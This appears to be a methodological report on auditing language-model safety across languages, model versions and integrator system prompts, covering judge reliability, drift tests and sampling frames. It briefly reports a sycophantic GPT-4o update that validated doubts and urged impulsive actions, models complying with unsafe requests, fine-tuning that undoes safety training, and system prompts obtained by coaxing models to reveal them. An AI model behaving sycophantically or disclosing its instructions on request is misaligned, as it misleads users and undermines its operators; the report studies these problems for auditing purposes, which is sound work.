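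Researchers can detect translation effects by translating a test twice. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places the respondent on an economic and a social axis. They used the official English, Spanish and French versions, then repeated the test with new machine translations, which reworded 55 of the 62 Spanish statements. Of the 13 differences between languages that had held up when the researchers resampled the statements, 12 held up again with the new translations. Six differences that had failed this check now passed it. The broad pattern was therefore stable across translations, but several individual results were not.

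Filtering out bad translations can remove some kinds of item more than others. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated parts of 300 harmful requests into Chinese and Spanish, and kept a request only if every version of it passed their checks. This left 190 requests, including none of the 45 on copyright and only 3 of the 20 on chemical and biological harm. Many were removed because of faults in the checking model, which marked 24 copyright requests as having lost their original intent even though they were still in the original English, and returned blank verdicts for many of the chemical and biological ones. An auditor should therefore compare the mix of items before and after such a filter, and have a person review the rejects in any category that shrinks sharply.

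### Failing to understand can look like refusing

A simple scoring rule will pass a model that answers a dangerous request with nonsense, because the reply gives no dangerous help. Azime and colleagues call this incidental non-assistance and found it often in African languages. In the joint exercise, a model answered a private question about one person's parentage with incoherent Telugu sentences about a film star, then switched to English to discuss Reese Witherspoon. The reply disclosed nothing private, but the model had not recognised the privacy problem.

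A model's weaker ability in another language can also make English look less safe for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Gaikwad dropped 25 copyright requests from the results because the model reproduced English song lyrics on demand but could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics.

Auditors can limit both errors by giving the judge a third label, for responses that neither help nor refuse. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for such responses partway through their exercise. Auditors can also include harmless requests, since a model that cannot understand Telugu will fail on those too. Lee and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one and found that refusals of the harmless requests also rose in Korean, roughly doubling for some models. Some of the apparent safety in Korean therefore came from a general reluctance to answer. When they counted only responses that engaged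 with the harmful request, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful detail in Korean, which could reflect either better safeguards or less capable answers.

Another approach is to ask the model what the request means. Zhou and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which correctly restated both parts of the request for 70% of the prompts. Limiting the analysis to those prompts left the main differences at about 5 and 6 points, close to the original 5.3. However, the prompts the model understood are easier than the full set, so auditors should report the restricted result alongside the full one.

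### Judges are weaker in some languages

In the joint exercise, the model judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed on 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. The most common disagreements were over responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, which the judge accepted because of the warning.

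These figures do not rank the judge's ability in each language. Jailbreaking caused the most disagreement in every language other than English where the institutes tested it, so leaving it out probably lowered the Cantonese figure. Different people also annotated different languages, and a strict Japanese annotator would raise the Japanese figure. But the results do show that it isn't enough to check the judge only in languages with little training text, because Japanese has plenty and had the worst result.

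Choosing the judge using English data carries a similar risk. Lee and colleagues compared 2,024 possible panels of three judge models with human labels, using F1, a score that reaches 1 only if a panel flags every harmful detail and nothing else. The panel that scored best on the original English prompts, at 0.88, scored only 0.75 on Korean prompts with Korean settings, where another panel scored 0.86. They chose a third panel that did reasonably well on all versions.

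An automated judge can also flag almost nothing outside the languages it was trained to judge. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, used a sentiment classifier to score 12,933 answers about companies in eight languages. It labelled 36% of the English answers negative, but under 1% of the answers in the other languages. English was the only one of the eight in the classifier's documented sentiment training data. The English answers may have been more critical, but nobody labelled them by hand to check. A safety classifier that behaved the same way would make a model look safe in every language except English.

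Gaikwad may have underestimated the gap for this reason. The judge was a small version of Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers, and no Yoruba speaker checked its labels. Azime and colleagues found that Llama Guard models tended to miss harmful prompts in African languages, and the models may also miss harmful responses.

The effect on a failure rate is easy to calculate. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly fails. The rate that the judge reports is then:

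q = ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose the invented model fails 5% of the time in both English and Telugu, and the judge wrongly fails 1% of acceptable responses in both. If it catches 90% of the English failures and 60% of the Telugu ones, it reports 5.5% for English and 4.0% for Telugu. The audit would find Telugu safer when the two are equal. If the auditor knows s and f for each language, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

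p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Estimating s requires many human labels in that language. A random sample of 200 responses with a 5% failure rate contains about ten failures, too few to distinguish a judge that catches 60% of failures from one that catches 90%. It is more efficient to label most of the responses the judge marked as failures and a random sample of those it passed, then weight the two groups by their sizes.

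### One conversation can contain several languages

So far "language" has meant the language of the whole message. Zhou and colleagues split each of 190 requests into the instruction, such as "write a script", and the harmful content, such as "exploit vulnerabilities". They compared refusal rates when only the instruction was translated with those when only the harmful content was translated into the same language, leaving the rest in English.

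Mistral Small 4 refused 13.7 percentage points more often when the instruction was in Spanish than when the harmful content was. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference was 5.3 points in both Spanish and Chinese. DeepSeek's model showed a difference only in Spanish, and GPT-5.4 mini, which refused at least 97% of the time in every version, showed almost none. Only Mistral's difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The harmful content was also longer than the instruction, at about 14 Chinese characters against 6, so the amount of foreign text may matter more than its role in the sentence.

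The finding matters for integrators because their system prompts are often in a different language from their users' messages. A phone company may write its system prompt in English and serve customers who write in Swahili. Zhou and colleagues kept the system prompt in English throughout, so their results do not show the effect of translating it. But the results do give auditors good reason to record the two languages separately rather than assume that only the user's language matters. If the invented audit tested each integrator prompt both in English and in the user's language, its 12 languages would make 23 pairings, and the grid would grow from 1,440 configurations to 2,760.

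### Language effects depend on the prompt

An auditor can measure the effect of Swahili under one integrator prompt and add it to the results for the other 39 only if language shifts behaviour by about the same amount under every prompt. In Lee and colleagues' open-weight models, the Korean results reversed when the tricks were removed, which is a reason not to assume that it does.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues found a similar dependence in political answers. Without a persona, Qwen 2.5's answers did not differ reliably between any two of the three languages. When the prompt assigned it one of five Argentine political identities, its answers differed reliably between languages under four of them. Mistral Large's answers differed between languages under the neutral prompt, but the personas did not reproduce those differences. Between 40 and 50% of the pairwise rankings of models in English also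 reversed in Spanish or French, though some of those pairs were nearly tied in English.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report less alarming results in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They gave the same questionnaire to eight open-weight models in 14 languages, and varied the instructions, answer format and persona wording at the same time. The standard deviation in a model's score due to language was often 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10, which implies a typical difference of about 0.7 to 1.1 points between two languages. Models given different political personas usually kept their relative positions in every language.

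The two results are closer than they seem. Levy Yeyati and colleagues' largest shift, 4.8 points between English and French, came from GPT-3.5, a much older model, while the shifts for GPT-5.2 ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 points. Debevc and colleagues also averaged over many wordings, which smooths out effects that appear under only one of them. An integrator's customers encounter only one wording, so the average may understate the effect of language on the responses they see.

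Their method suits an auditor with a small budget. They drew 300 configurations from 134,400 possible ones for each combination of model, persona and numerical precision, so each language appeared about 21 times among varied settings. The sample gives a good estimate of the average effect of language but, as they point out, cannot identify every interaction. In the invented audit, testing each language under many integrator prompts would likewise keep its result from depending on one prompt. To check a suspicion about one pair, such as Swahili under the phone company's prompt, the auditor would need to test that pair separately.

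### Choosing the languages

In the invented audit, a response in Telugu costs about as much as one in English, but preparing the Telugu test costs more. Covering 11 languages besides English requires 2,200 translated items, native speakers to check them, and human labels to check the judge. An auditor may be able to prepare only some of the languages properly, and the rule for choosing them determines which conclusions the results can support.

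Choosing languages by number of speakers is simple and needs no data from the developer, so it suits outside auditors and audits done before a product launches. It also lets the auditor state how many people speak the tested languages. But a language's number of speakers can differ greatly from its number of users, and results in the largest languages may be a poor guide to behaviour in smaller ones.

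Traffic is a better guide to present use, if the developer will share it. Suppose the tested languages carry 95% of traffic and the model fails 1% of the time in them. The overall failure rate must then lie between 0.95%, if the model never fails in the remaining languages, and 5.95%, if it always does. These bounds require no assumptions about the untested languages, but they don't show how often the model fails in them. Traffic also reflects past quality, because people who get poor answers in Yoruba may switch to English or stop using the model.

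Choosing by training resources means testing some languages with a lot of text in the training data and some with little. Languages with little text are a reasonable place to look for failures, but scarcity is too weak a basis for predicting failure rates in untested languages. Such predictions would work if failures rose steadily as text became scarcer. The order of Faruna's four languages roughly fits that pattern, but the lag in Mandarin and Japanese and Gaikwad's equal counts for Hindi and Yoruba do not. Debevc and colleagues also saw no simple pattern of this kind in political answers. In addition, developers rarely publish the language mix of their training data.

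An auditor can also rank languages by expected risk, multiplying traffic by a guess at the failure rate and, where possible, by the severity of the harm. This rule suits a search for serious problems. The measured failure rate will overstate the average, since the auditor picked languages that looked risky. The auditor may also miss whole languages because, as Gaikwad notes, databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news in English.

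Linguists use typological sampling to study which features languages have in common. They group languages by family and region and take a few from each group, to avoid treating related languages such as Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, which all inherited much from Latin, as independent cases. For an auditor, this increases the chance of finding failures linked to a script or a type of grammar. But results in one language can't stand in for results in its relatives, because a model's behaviour also depends on its training data in each language. GPT-3.5's economic score, for example, differed by 2.7 points between Spanish and French, which are closely related.

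Real projects combine these rules and also consider whether qualified annotators are available. Azime and colleagues weighed this alongside speakers, web resources, linguistic and geographical diversity, and earlier datasets. The institutes in the joint exercise likewise chose languages in which they had fluent staff. This is sensible because an unchecked result may be worthless, but languages without available annotators may also be the ones that developers have tested least. Neither sample can be used to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in the languages left out.

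A claim about the omitted languages requires a random draw. If the invented auditor could prepare six of the 12 languages, they might choose the three with the most traffic and the one that looks riskiest, then draw two at random from the other eight. Those two would give an unbiased but rough estimate of the average failure rate across all eight. If failure rates among the eight had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the standard error would be about 2.4 points even with unlimited responses in both languages. Reducing it would require preparing at least one more randomly drawn language.

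## When does a result for one model version still hold for the next?

The invented audit covers three versions of a model, and people will soon want to apply its findings to a fourth. The version's name is a poor guide to whether the findings still hold, because companies sometimes change a model's behaviour without changing its name, and a new name does not show how much the behaviour has changed.

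### What can change under one name

A provider can further train a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or quantise them, which means storing them less precisely so that the model costs less to run. It can also change the serving software, the filters that block some requests and answers, or the system prompt in its own products. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) add routing, tools and document retrieval to this list. They call a change silent if the provider does not publicly link it to a named version and a date.

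Some model names are aliases, which point to whatever version the provider currently recommends. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months. A dated snapshot is supposed to stay fixed, so auditors should test snapshots wherever they can. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer versioned names, but only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

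Even the right snapshot can behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own interface does not. Of seven hosting companies, only Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. None of the nine developers lets outsiders confirm that the model answering them is the one in the safety report. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reached the same conclusion about the public documentation of 13 providers.

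The best-known change of weights, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, lasted only a few days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it on 28 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported OpenAI's explanation that training had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. A quarterly audit could easily have missed the episode, and so could an audit through the API, the interface for integrators, because ChatGPT ran its own custom GPT-4o. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that this custom model had already had five major updates.

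A chatbot's behaviour can change when only its system prompt does. On 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, and Grok began making claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the edit unauthorised, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the edit had bypassed the company's review process and that xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on. An auditor who checked only for new model versions would have missed the change.

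### Watching for changes between audits

In an early study of drift, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. The study took thousands of queries. It also did not show silent change under a fixed name, because OpenAI had labelled the versions as different. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) makes both points and reports that a later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

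Chauvin and colleagues' own method is far cheaper. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so they use a permutation test. They measure the difference between earlier and later readings, then pool the readings and split them at random many times, measuring the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the random ones, the model has probably changed.

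Researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each one model as served by one provider, for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, and none were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed what had happened.

An auditor can use this method to decide when to look more closely. But only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a widely used gateway, return the necessary probabilities. A changed response to "x" also gives no information about the failure rate. And a new filter that blocks only dangerous requests would probably leave the response to "x" unchanged.

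### Testing for a change in behaviour

To find out whether failures have become more common, the auditor has to score responses from both versions. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turn this into a betting game. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the versions differ:

1. Send the next prompt to both versions and score each response between 0 and 1.
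2. Convert each score into a number between −½ and ½ with a small neural network, φ, trained only on earlier prompts.
3. Multiply the money by [1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)] / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance, the amount of change that the auditor is willing to accept.
4. Stop and report a change if the money has reached 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the target is 20.
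5. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and go on to the next prompt.

Suppose φ is always 0.2 for a pass and −0.2 for a failure, and the tolerance is zero. The money grows by 40% when the old version passes and the new one fails, shrinks by 40% when the reverse happens, and otherwise stays the same. Nine new failures with no improvements bring it to 20.7. If the failure rate rises from 5% to 10% and every old failure persists, it takes about 180 prompts to see nine new failures.

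If the versions behave alike, the gains and losses balance on average, so the expected amount never rises above one unit. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most one in 20, however long the game continues. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as the money reaches the target. An ordinary 5% significance test does not allow this, because every extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. Failing to reach 20, however, does not prove that the versions behave alike.

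For pass-or-fail labels, the tolerance corresponds to a difference in failure rates. With bets of this size, accepting a change of up to 2 percentage points means setting ε to 0.008. Detecting the same rise from 5% to 10% would then take about 340 prompts.

Richter and colleagues needed between about 100 and 2,000 prompts to detect a change between model versions. In one experiment, they fine-tuned three small models to undo their safety training and scored the toxicity of the responses. The test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. In a translation experiment, it detected a switch to a much better translator within 100 prompts in nearly every run. Each prompt needs a response from both versions, but saved responses can be used if the developer has retired one of them.

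The researchers warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that set off bad behaviour. It can also miss more ordinary changes. If the failure rate rose from 5% to 10% in Telugu and stayed the same in the other 11 languages, the overall rate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. The auditor could instead run 12 tests, one per language. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, each test statistic would need to reach 240 instead of 20, which takes 17 new failures in that language instead of nine.

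Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, study one prompt at a time. They collect k responses from each version and use an embedding model to convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare how similar the old responses are to one another with how similar they are to the new ones, and run a permutation test on the difference. This method needs no judge, but it can only show that the meaning of the answers has shifted, not whether they got worse.

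Rauba and colleagues don't recommend a value for k. At 20 responses per side, testing all 200 items in a single configuration would take 8,000 responses, so the method suits a handful of important items, such as the fever question. The result can also depend on the embedding model. When the researchers added "act as a doctor" to a medical question, the shift was significant with three embedding models but not with a fourth.

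### Does the interface serve the model it names?

Integrators often reach a model through a hosting company, which can save money by serving a quantised copy or a cheaper model. If the model's weights are public, an auditor can run them and compare the responses with the host's. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten responses to each of 25 prompts from both the host and the public weights, then tested whether the text differed more between the two sources than within each one. The test had a median 77% chance of detecting an altered model. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit.

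*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test was much weaker at detecting quantised copies of small models, and no better than chance when a provider used a different model for only a fifth of requests. Differences in serving software could also make honest providers fail the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed taking one response per prompt from the provider and ranking it among many from the reference model. If the two models match, every rank should be equally likely.

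*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm, tries to allow for legitimate differences in temperature, hidden system prompts and repetition penalties. It calculates how improbable each response is under the reference model, corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the responses that remain extreme. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. After the company calibrated the two earlier tests to accept the same legitimate variation, they detected no swaps in the settings where it compared them.

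All three of the weaker settings involved the previous release of the same model. In one of them, *API-TAIL* almost never detected the swap, even with 400 requests. An auditor therefore can't rely on it to tell whether a host has moved from one version to the next. For closed models, outsiders have no reference weights and can only compare an interface's current outputs with its earlier ones.

### The same items or fresh ones

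Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 pairs of item and configuration on an old version A and a new version B. A fails 5% of them and B fails 7%. The variance of the difference for one pair is:

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

For pass-or-fail results, Var(A) is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and Var(B) is 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.0651. If the auditor draws fresh pairs for B, the covariance is zero and the variances add up to 0.1126. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.06 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 2-point rise runs from −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

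If both versions get the same pairs and 4% fail on both, the covariance is 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.0365. The variance drops to 0.0396 and the standard error to 0.63 points, so the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points. With fresh pairs, an audit would need about 2,840 responses per version to reach the same standard error. The gain depends on failures recurring on the same pairs. If every pair had the same chance of failing, the covariance would be zero and reusing the pairs would not reduce the variance.

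Reusing items has a cost, however. Developers may train on them, deliberately or because the items have leaked, and Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers could optimise for a fixed set while behaviour drifts elsewhere. A rotating panel, a design that statistical offices use for employment surveys, is a compromise. The auditor keeps 150 of the 200 items at each audit and replaces the other 50, so every item serves four times. In the example, this keeps 750 of the 1,000 pairs:

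| Pairs in the second audit | Standard error of the change (points) |
|---|---|
| All fresh | 1.06 |
| Three quarters kept, simple difference | 0.76 |
| Three quarters kept, best weighting | 0.69 |
| All kept | 0.63 |

The best weighted estimate combines separate estimates of the change from the kept and replaced pairs, with more weight on the more precise one. Here the kept pairs get about 90% of the weight. All four figures are calculated as if the pairs were independent, and the clustering of responses by item would raise them.

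Because the result depends so heavily on the kept pairs, the auditor should first check whether the new version was trained on them. If the old version is still available, the auditor can run the 250 new pairs on it too. If the new version improves on the kept pairs but not on the new ones, it was probably trained on the kept pairs. With these numbers, the check can detect only a gap of about 3 points or more between the two improvements.

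*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, also recommends testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. It tracks the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions. In the example that share is 4%, because 3% of pairs fail only in the new version and 1% only in the old. But if every pair had a 5% chance of failing on each run, two runs of the same version would differ on 9.5% of pairs. The auditor needs to run the old version twice to know how much disagreement to expect by chance.

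The same judges must also score both versions. *Model Audit*, a rerun of an earlier study, put 828 political questions to nine newer models in English and Chinese. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese. The rerun also replaced the original judges with a panel of six and dropped the questions that a model refused, nearly a quarter of the total for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparing its figures with the original ones would therefore mix changes in the models with changes in the method. Auditors can avoid this by saving every response and having the new judges score the old ones too.

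### Differences that no item covers

A fixed set of items can only detect changes that someone thought to test for. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a freer search, in which an agent writes its own prompts, sends them to two models, and has up to ten rounds to find and confirm a consistent difference. The researchers ran this search 50 times on each pair of models.

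Some of the differences it found concern safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro added them only when the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that its predecessor always refused. When the agent compared two identical models, it seldom reported a difference.

The agent did worse with a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman. It found real differences in length and formatting but never found that assumption. An auditor could use such agents to suggest new items for the rotating panel, then measure the difference on fresh responses. The auditor can't estimate a failure rate from the agent's own examples, because the agent searched for prompts on which the models differ.

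### What earlier results can still contribute

An old estimate can make a new one more precise if the auditor allows for the change between versions. Suppose the old audit used 12,000 responses, for a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and the new one uses 1,000, for a standard error of 0.7. If failure rates typically move by 2 points from one version to the next, using the old estimate to predict the new rate gives an error of √(0.2² + 2²), or about 2 points. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error then gives the old one 11% of the weight. If rates typically move by only 0.3 points, the old estimate gets 79%.

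Three or four past updates give a poor estimate of how much the failure rate typically changes between versions. An auditor who had seen only routine updates would have trusted the old result too much when a version like the April 2025 GPT-4o was released. It is safer to use old results for planning, such as deciding which languages need the most responses, and to base the published failure rate on the new version alone.

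Retesting only the old failures can make a model appear to improve when it has not. If a model fails at random 10% of the time on every pair, the pairs that failed in the first audit will fail only about 10% of the time in the second. About 90% of the failures would seem to be fixed even if the developer had changed nothing. Retesting a random sample of earlier passes as well would correct this impression, since about 10% of them would now fail.

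### When to repeat the full audit

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, with thresholds they offer as illustrations. A large shift in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. Drift in responses to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as a filter or system prompt would require only disclosure. This last rule looks too weak for an auditor, because the Grok edit changed a component and disclosure alone would not have shown what the bot had started to say.

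Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, argue for repeating tests after any update to a prompt or its deployment context. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing updates in the configuration the company will deploy, including its tools and stored memory. Neither recommendation requires a full audit every time. After a change of snapshot, precision, serving software, filter or prompt, the auditor could run a short paired test in every language, adding items on whatever the change was meant to affect. For a filter, these should include both safe and unsafe requests.

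A new generation of model justifies a full audit from the start, because the old results give little idea of where it will fail. A full audit is also justified if a short test's result exceeds the tolerance in any language, or if a new tool lets the model do things the old items didn't cover. If the auditor saves the old responses, a short test of 1,000 pairs requires only 1,000 new responses, and a year of monthly tests requires the same number as one full audit.

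## From what list can integrator prompts be sampled?

The hypothetical auditor can copy the 12 languages and 3 versions from the developer's documentation, but nobody publishes a similar list of integrator prompts. The auditor must draw the 40 prompts from another source, and the audit's failure rate applies only to prompts like the ones in that source.

Survey statisticians call the list from which they draw a sample the sampling frame. Undercoverage means that the frame leaves out part of the population, which biases the estimate:

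bias = missing share × (failure rate in the frame − failure rate outside it)

Suppose the prompts in the sampling frame account for 60% of traffic and fail 4% of the time, while the rest fail 9% of the time. The true failure rate is 6%, but sampling only from the frame gives an estimate of 4% on average, a bias of 0.4 × (4 − 9) = −2 percentage points. An auditor can sometimes estimate the share of traffic outside the frame, but rarely its failure rate.

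The auditor also needs usage weights, which are each prompt's share of real traffic. Without them, the prompt from a student's abandoned project counts as much as the prompt from a bank's help desk.

### What counts as one prompt

Integrators often write templates with slots that their software fills in for each request. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) studied prompts in public code and found that 94% of those with supporting material left a slot for it instead of writing it in. A pharmacy that inserts each customer's order history therefore sends a different text every time. The simplest rule is to count the fixed part of the template as one prompt, but the auditor must still decide whether tool descriptions belong to the fixed part.

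The frame also needs a date because prompts change. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) shows that xAI repeatedly edited a Grok prompt within one week of July 2025, removing and adding instructions about political incorrectness and independence from the company's views. Twelve dated prompts that Anthropic published for its Sonnet models changed by an average of 1,319 words from one to the next, counting additions and deletions.

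### Published and leaked prompts

The Sonnet figure comes from *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), which merged four volunteer-run collections into 407 prompts from 62 companies. Anthropic had published 31 of them. Most of the others were either reconstructions or leaks, which people obtain by coaxing a model into revealing its instructions.

Patsakis and colleagues had both the published and the leaked prompts for five Claude models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Safety policy took up 34.5% of the published text and 8.9% of the leaked text, which consisted mostly of instructions for using tools. An auditor who tested only the published prompts would leave out most of those instructions.

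Leaked texts are uncertain too. AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us* (2026) puts the Claude Fable 5 prompt at around 25,000 words, while the copy that Patsakis and colleagues analysed has 17,501. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked 88 prompts from six collections against other copies. It found another copy for 50 of the products, and the copies overlapped by more than 70% for only 22 of those. Some copies included tool definitions that others left out, and some came from different dates.

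Across the whole merged collection, Patsakis and colleagues assigned 58% of the words to tools and protocols and about 5% to safety policy. Among lines with emphatic wording such as "NEVER" or "MUST NOT", 639 concerned tools and 56 harmful content. The word shares are rough because the program that sorted the text classified only 35 of 48 passages correctly in a check.

Lin and colleagues asked whether the instructions serve users. Their method, *AISPA* (Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance), labels passages as protective or problematic along eight dimensions, including privacy, truthfulness and handling of unsafe requests. A model proposed labels, trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decision. Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 had one in every dimension. Thirty-four had at least one problematic instruction,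 such as telling the model never to admit that it is an AI. The true number may be higher, since a passage counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed.

The two studies are not independent, because they share three collections, which supplied 47 of the 88 *AISPA* prompts. Neither resembles a sample of integrators, and a pharmacy chain's prompt, for example, is unlikely to appear in either. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 210 of the 407 files in the merged collection, and the 37 chatbots in *AISPA* come from 13 product lines. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that leaks may over-represent products whose prompts are easy to extract. AI World reports that extraction has become harder, which could make this bias worse.

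Companies also copy from one another. RooCode, a coding assistant built from the open-source code of another assistant, Cline, shares 54% of the five-word sequences in its prompt with Cline's prompt. Tencent's CodeBuddy shares 50% with Cline's. If an auditor sampled all three prompts, the results would probably cluster and increase the design effect.

Leaked collections are also unreliable for measuring how often prompts change. One series of leaked Claude prompts shows over ten times as much revision per step as the official series. Patsakis and colleagues attribute this to instability in the leaked record, not to changes in the product.

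### Code repositories and app stores

Prompts in public code are closer to those ordinary integrators use. Basmov and colleagues collected 57,640 prompts from Python files on GitHub by searching for two common ways of calling a model. The prompts cover 62 languages and 77 domains, of which education is the most common. About 85% of the text whose language the researchers could identify is English. The collection leaves out closed-source software, other programming languages and firms that wrote their own code for calling models. It also includes many prompts that are not system prompts, and a public project may have no users.

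An earlier collection, PromptSet, holds 61,448 prompts from 20,598 Python projects. According to *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), many are fragments, because programmers often store the parts of a prompt separately and join them only when the software runs.

Another list is OpenAI's store of custom GPTs, chatbots that users configure with their own instructions. *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) analysed 334,000 of them, overwhelmingly in English. Custom GPTs also make up 1,107 of the 1,309 prompts that Neumann and colleagues collected. Their prompts average 2,841 characters, compared with 19,345 in one collection of prompts from commercial AI tools. This list would be a good sampling frame for auditing the store itself, but a weak one for auditing companies that serve customers in Swahili.

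### Traffic records and prompts the auditor writes

The developer's own traffic records are the best sampling frame, because they contain the prompts in use and how often each is used. They may miss integrators who reach the model through another company's cloud. No one has a complete record for open-weight models, because many hosts run them.

Outsiders can see a small part of this traffic. OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* (2026) lists token counts for apps that use the gateway and agree to tracking. In one snapshot, one agent, OpenClaw, accounted for 59% of the tokens used by the top 20 apps. When traffic is this concentrated, an auditor should include every prompt with very heavy traffic and sample only from the rest. The rankings provide weights but not the prompts themselves, so the auditor would still have to obtain those.

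An auditor can also write prompts or have a model generate them. This is the only option for product types that no list covers, and it allows controlled comparisons, such as between two prompts that are identical except for one added safety instruction. But the auditor can't use the results to estimate how often real products fail, because the auditor chose the prompts.

### Describing prompts by their attributes

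To compare a frame with real traffic, the auditor has to sort prompts into kinds. Neumann and colleagues identify seven topics that could serve as a starting checklist, including the model's role, its communication style, safety rules and the tools available to it. The invented auditor might use five attributes:

| Attribute | Levels | Pharmacy chain | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | health, coding, other | health | other |
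| Safety instruction | none, general, specific | specific | none |
| Persona | none, named character | none | none |
| Tools | none, read-only, able to act | read-only | none |
| Length | short, medium, long | medium | short |

These levels make 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 162 combinations, far more than the 40 prompts in the audit. The auditor could stratify by domain and tools, which gives nine groups, and then check that the sample is reasonably balanced on the other attributes.

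The table omits the phone company's limit of forty words per answer, which may affect the reply about a child's fever more than anything else in that prompt. The auditor could add an attribute for length limits, but any list of attributes will leave out some instructions. A list also does not show how instructions interact. Patsakis and colleagues found that 286 of the 407 files contain requests for both brevity and thoroughness, and a label of "asks for short answers" would not show which request the model follows. Testing several prompts in each group partly guards against these gaps, because if failure rates within a group range from 1% to 12%, the attributes are missing something important.

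Labels can also be wrong or unavailable. Basmov and colleagues used a model to label their prompts and checked 100 by hand. The model labelled the domain correctly in about 91% of these and the type of output requested in 60%. It could identify a specific domain for 57% of all the prompts. Mislabelling makes the groups more mixed and the estimate less precise, but it does not bias the estimate if the auditor uses the same labels to draw the sample and calculate the weights. Bias can arise when the weights come from someone else's labels.

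### Correcting a frame with too many coding assistants

Suppose the auditor draws 40 prompts at random from a frame in which 60% are coding assistants, although these produce only 30% of real responses. The sample happens to match the frame, with 24 coding, 4 health and 12 other prompts, and each gets the same number of test responses. All the figures are invented:

| Kind of prompt | Share of sample | Share of real responses | Weight | Failure rate |
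|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 2% |
| Health | 10% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Other | 30% | 60% | 2 | 6% |

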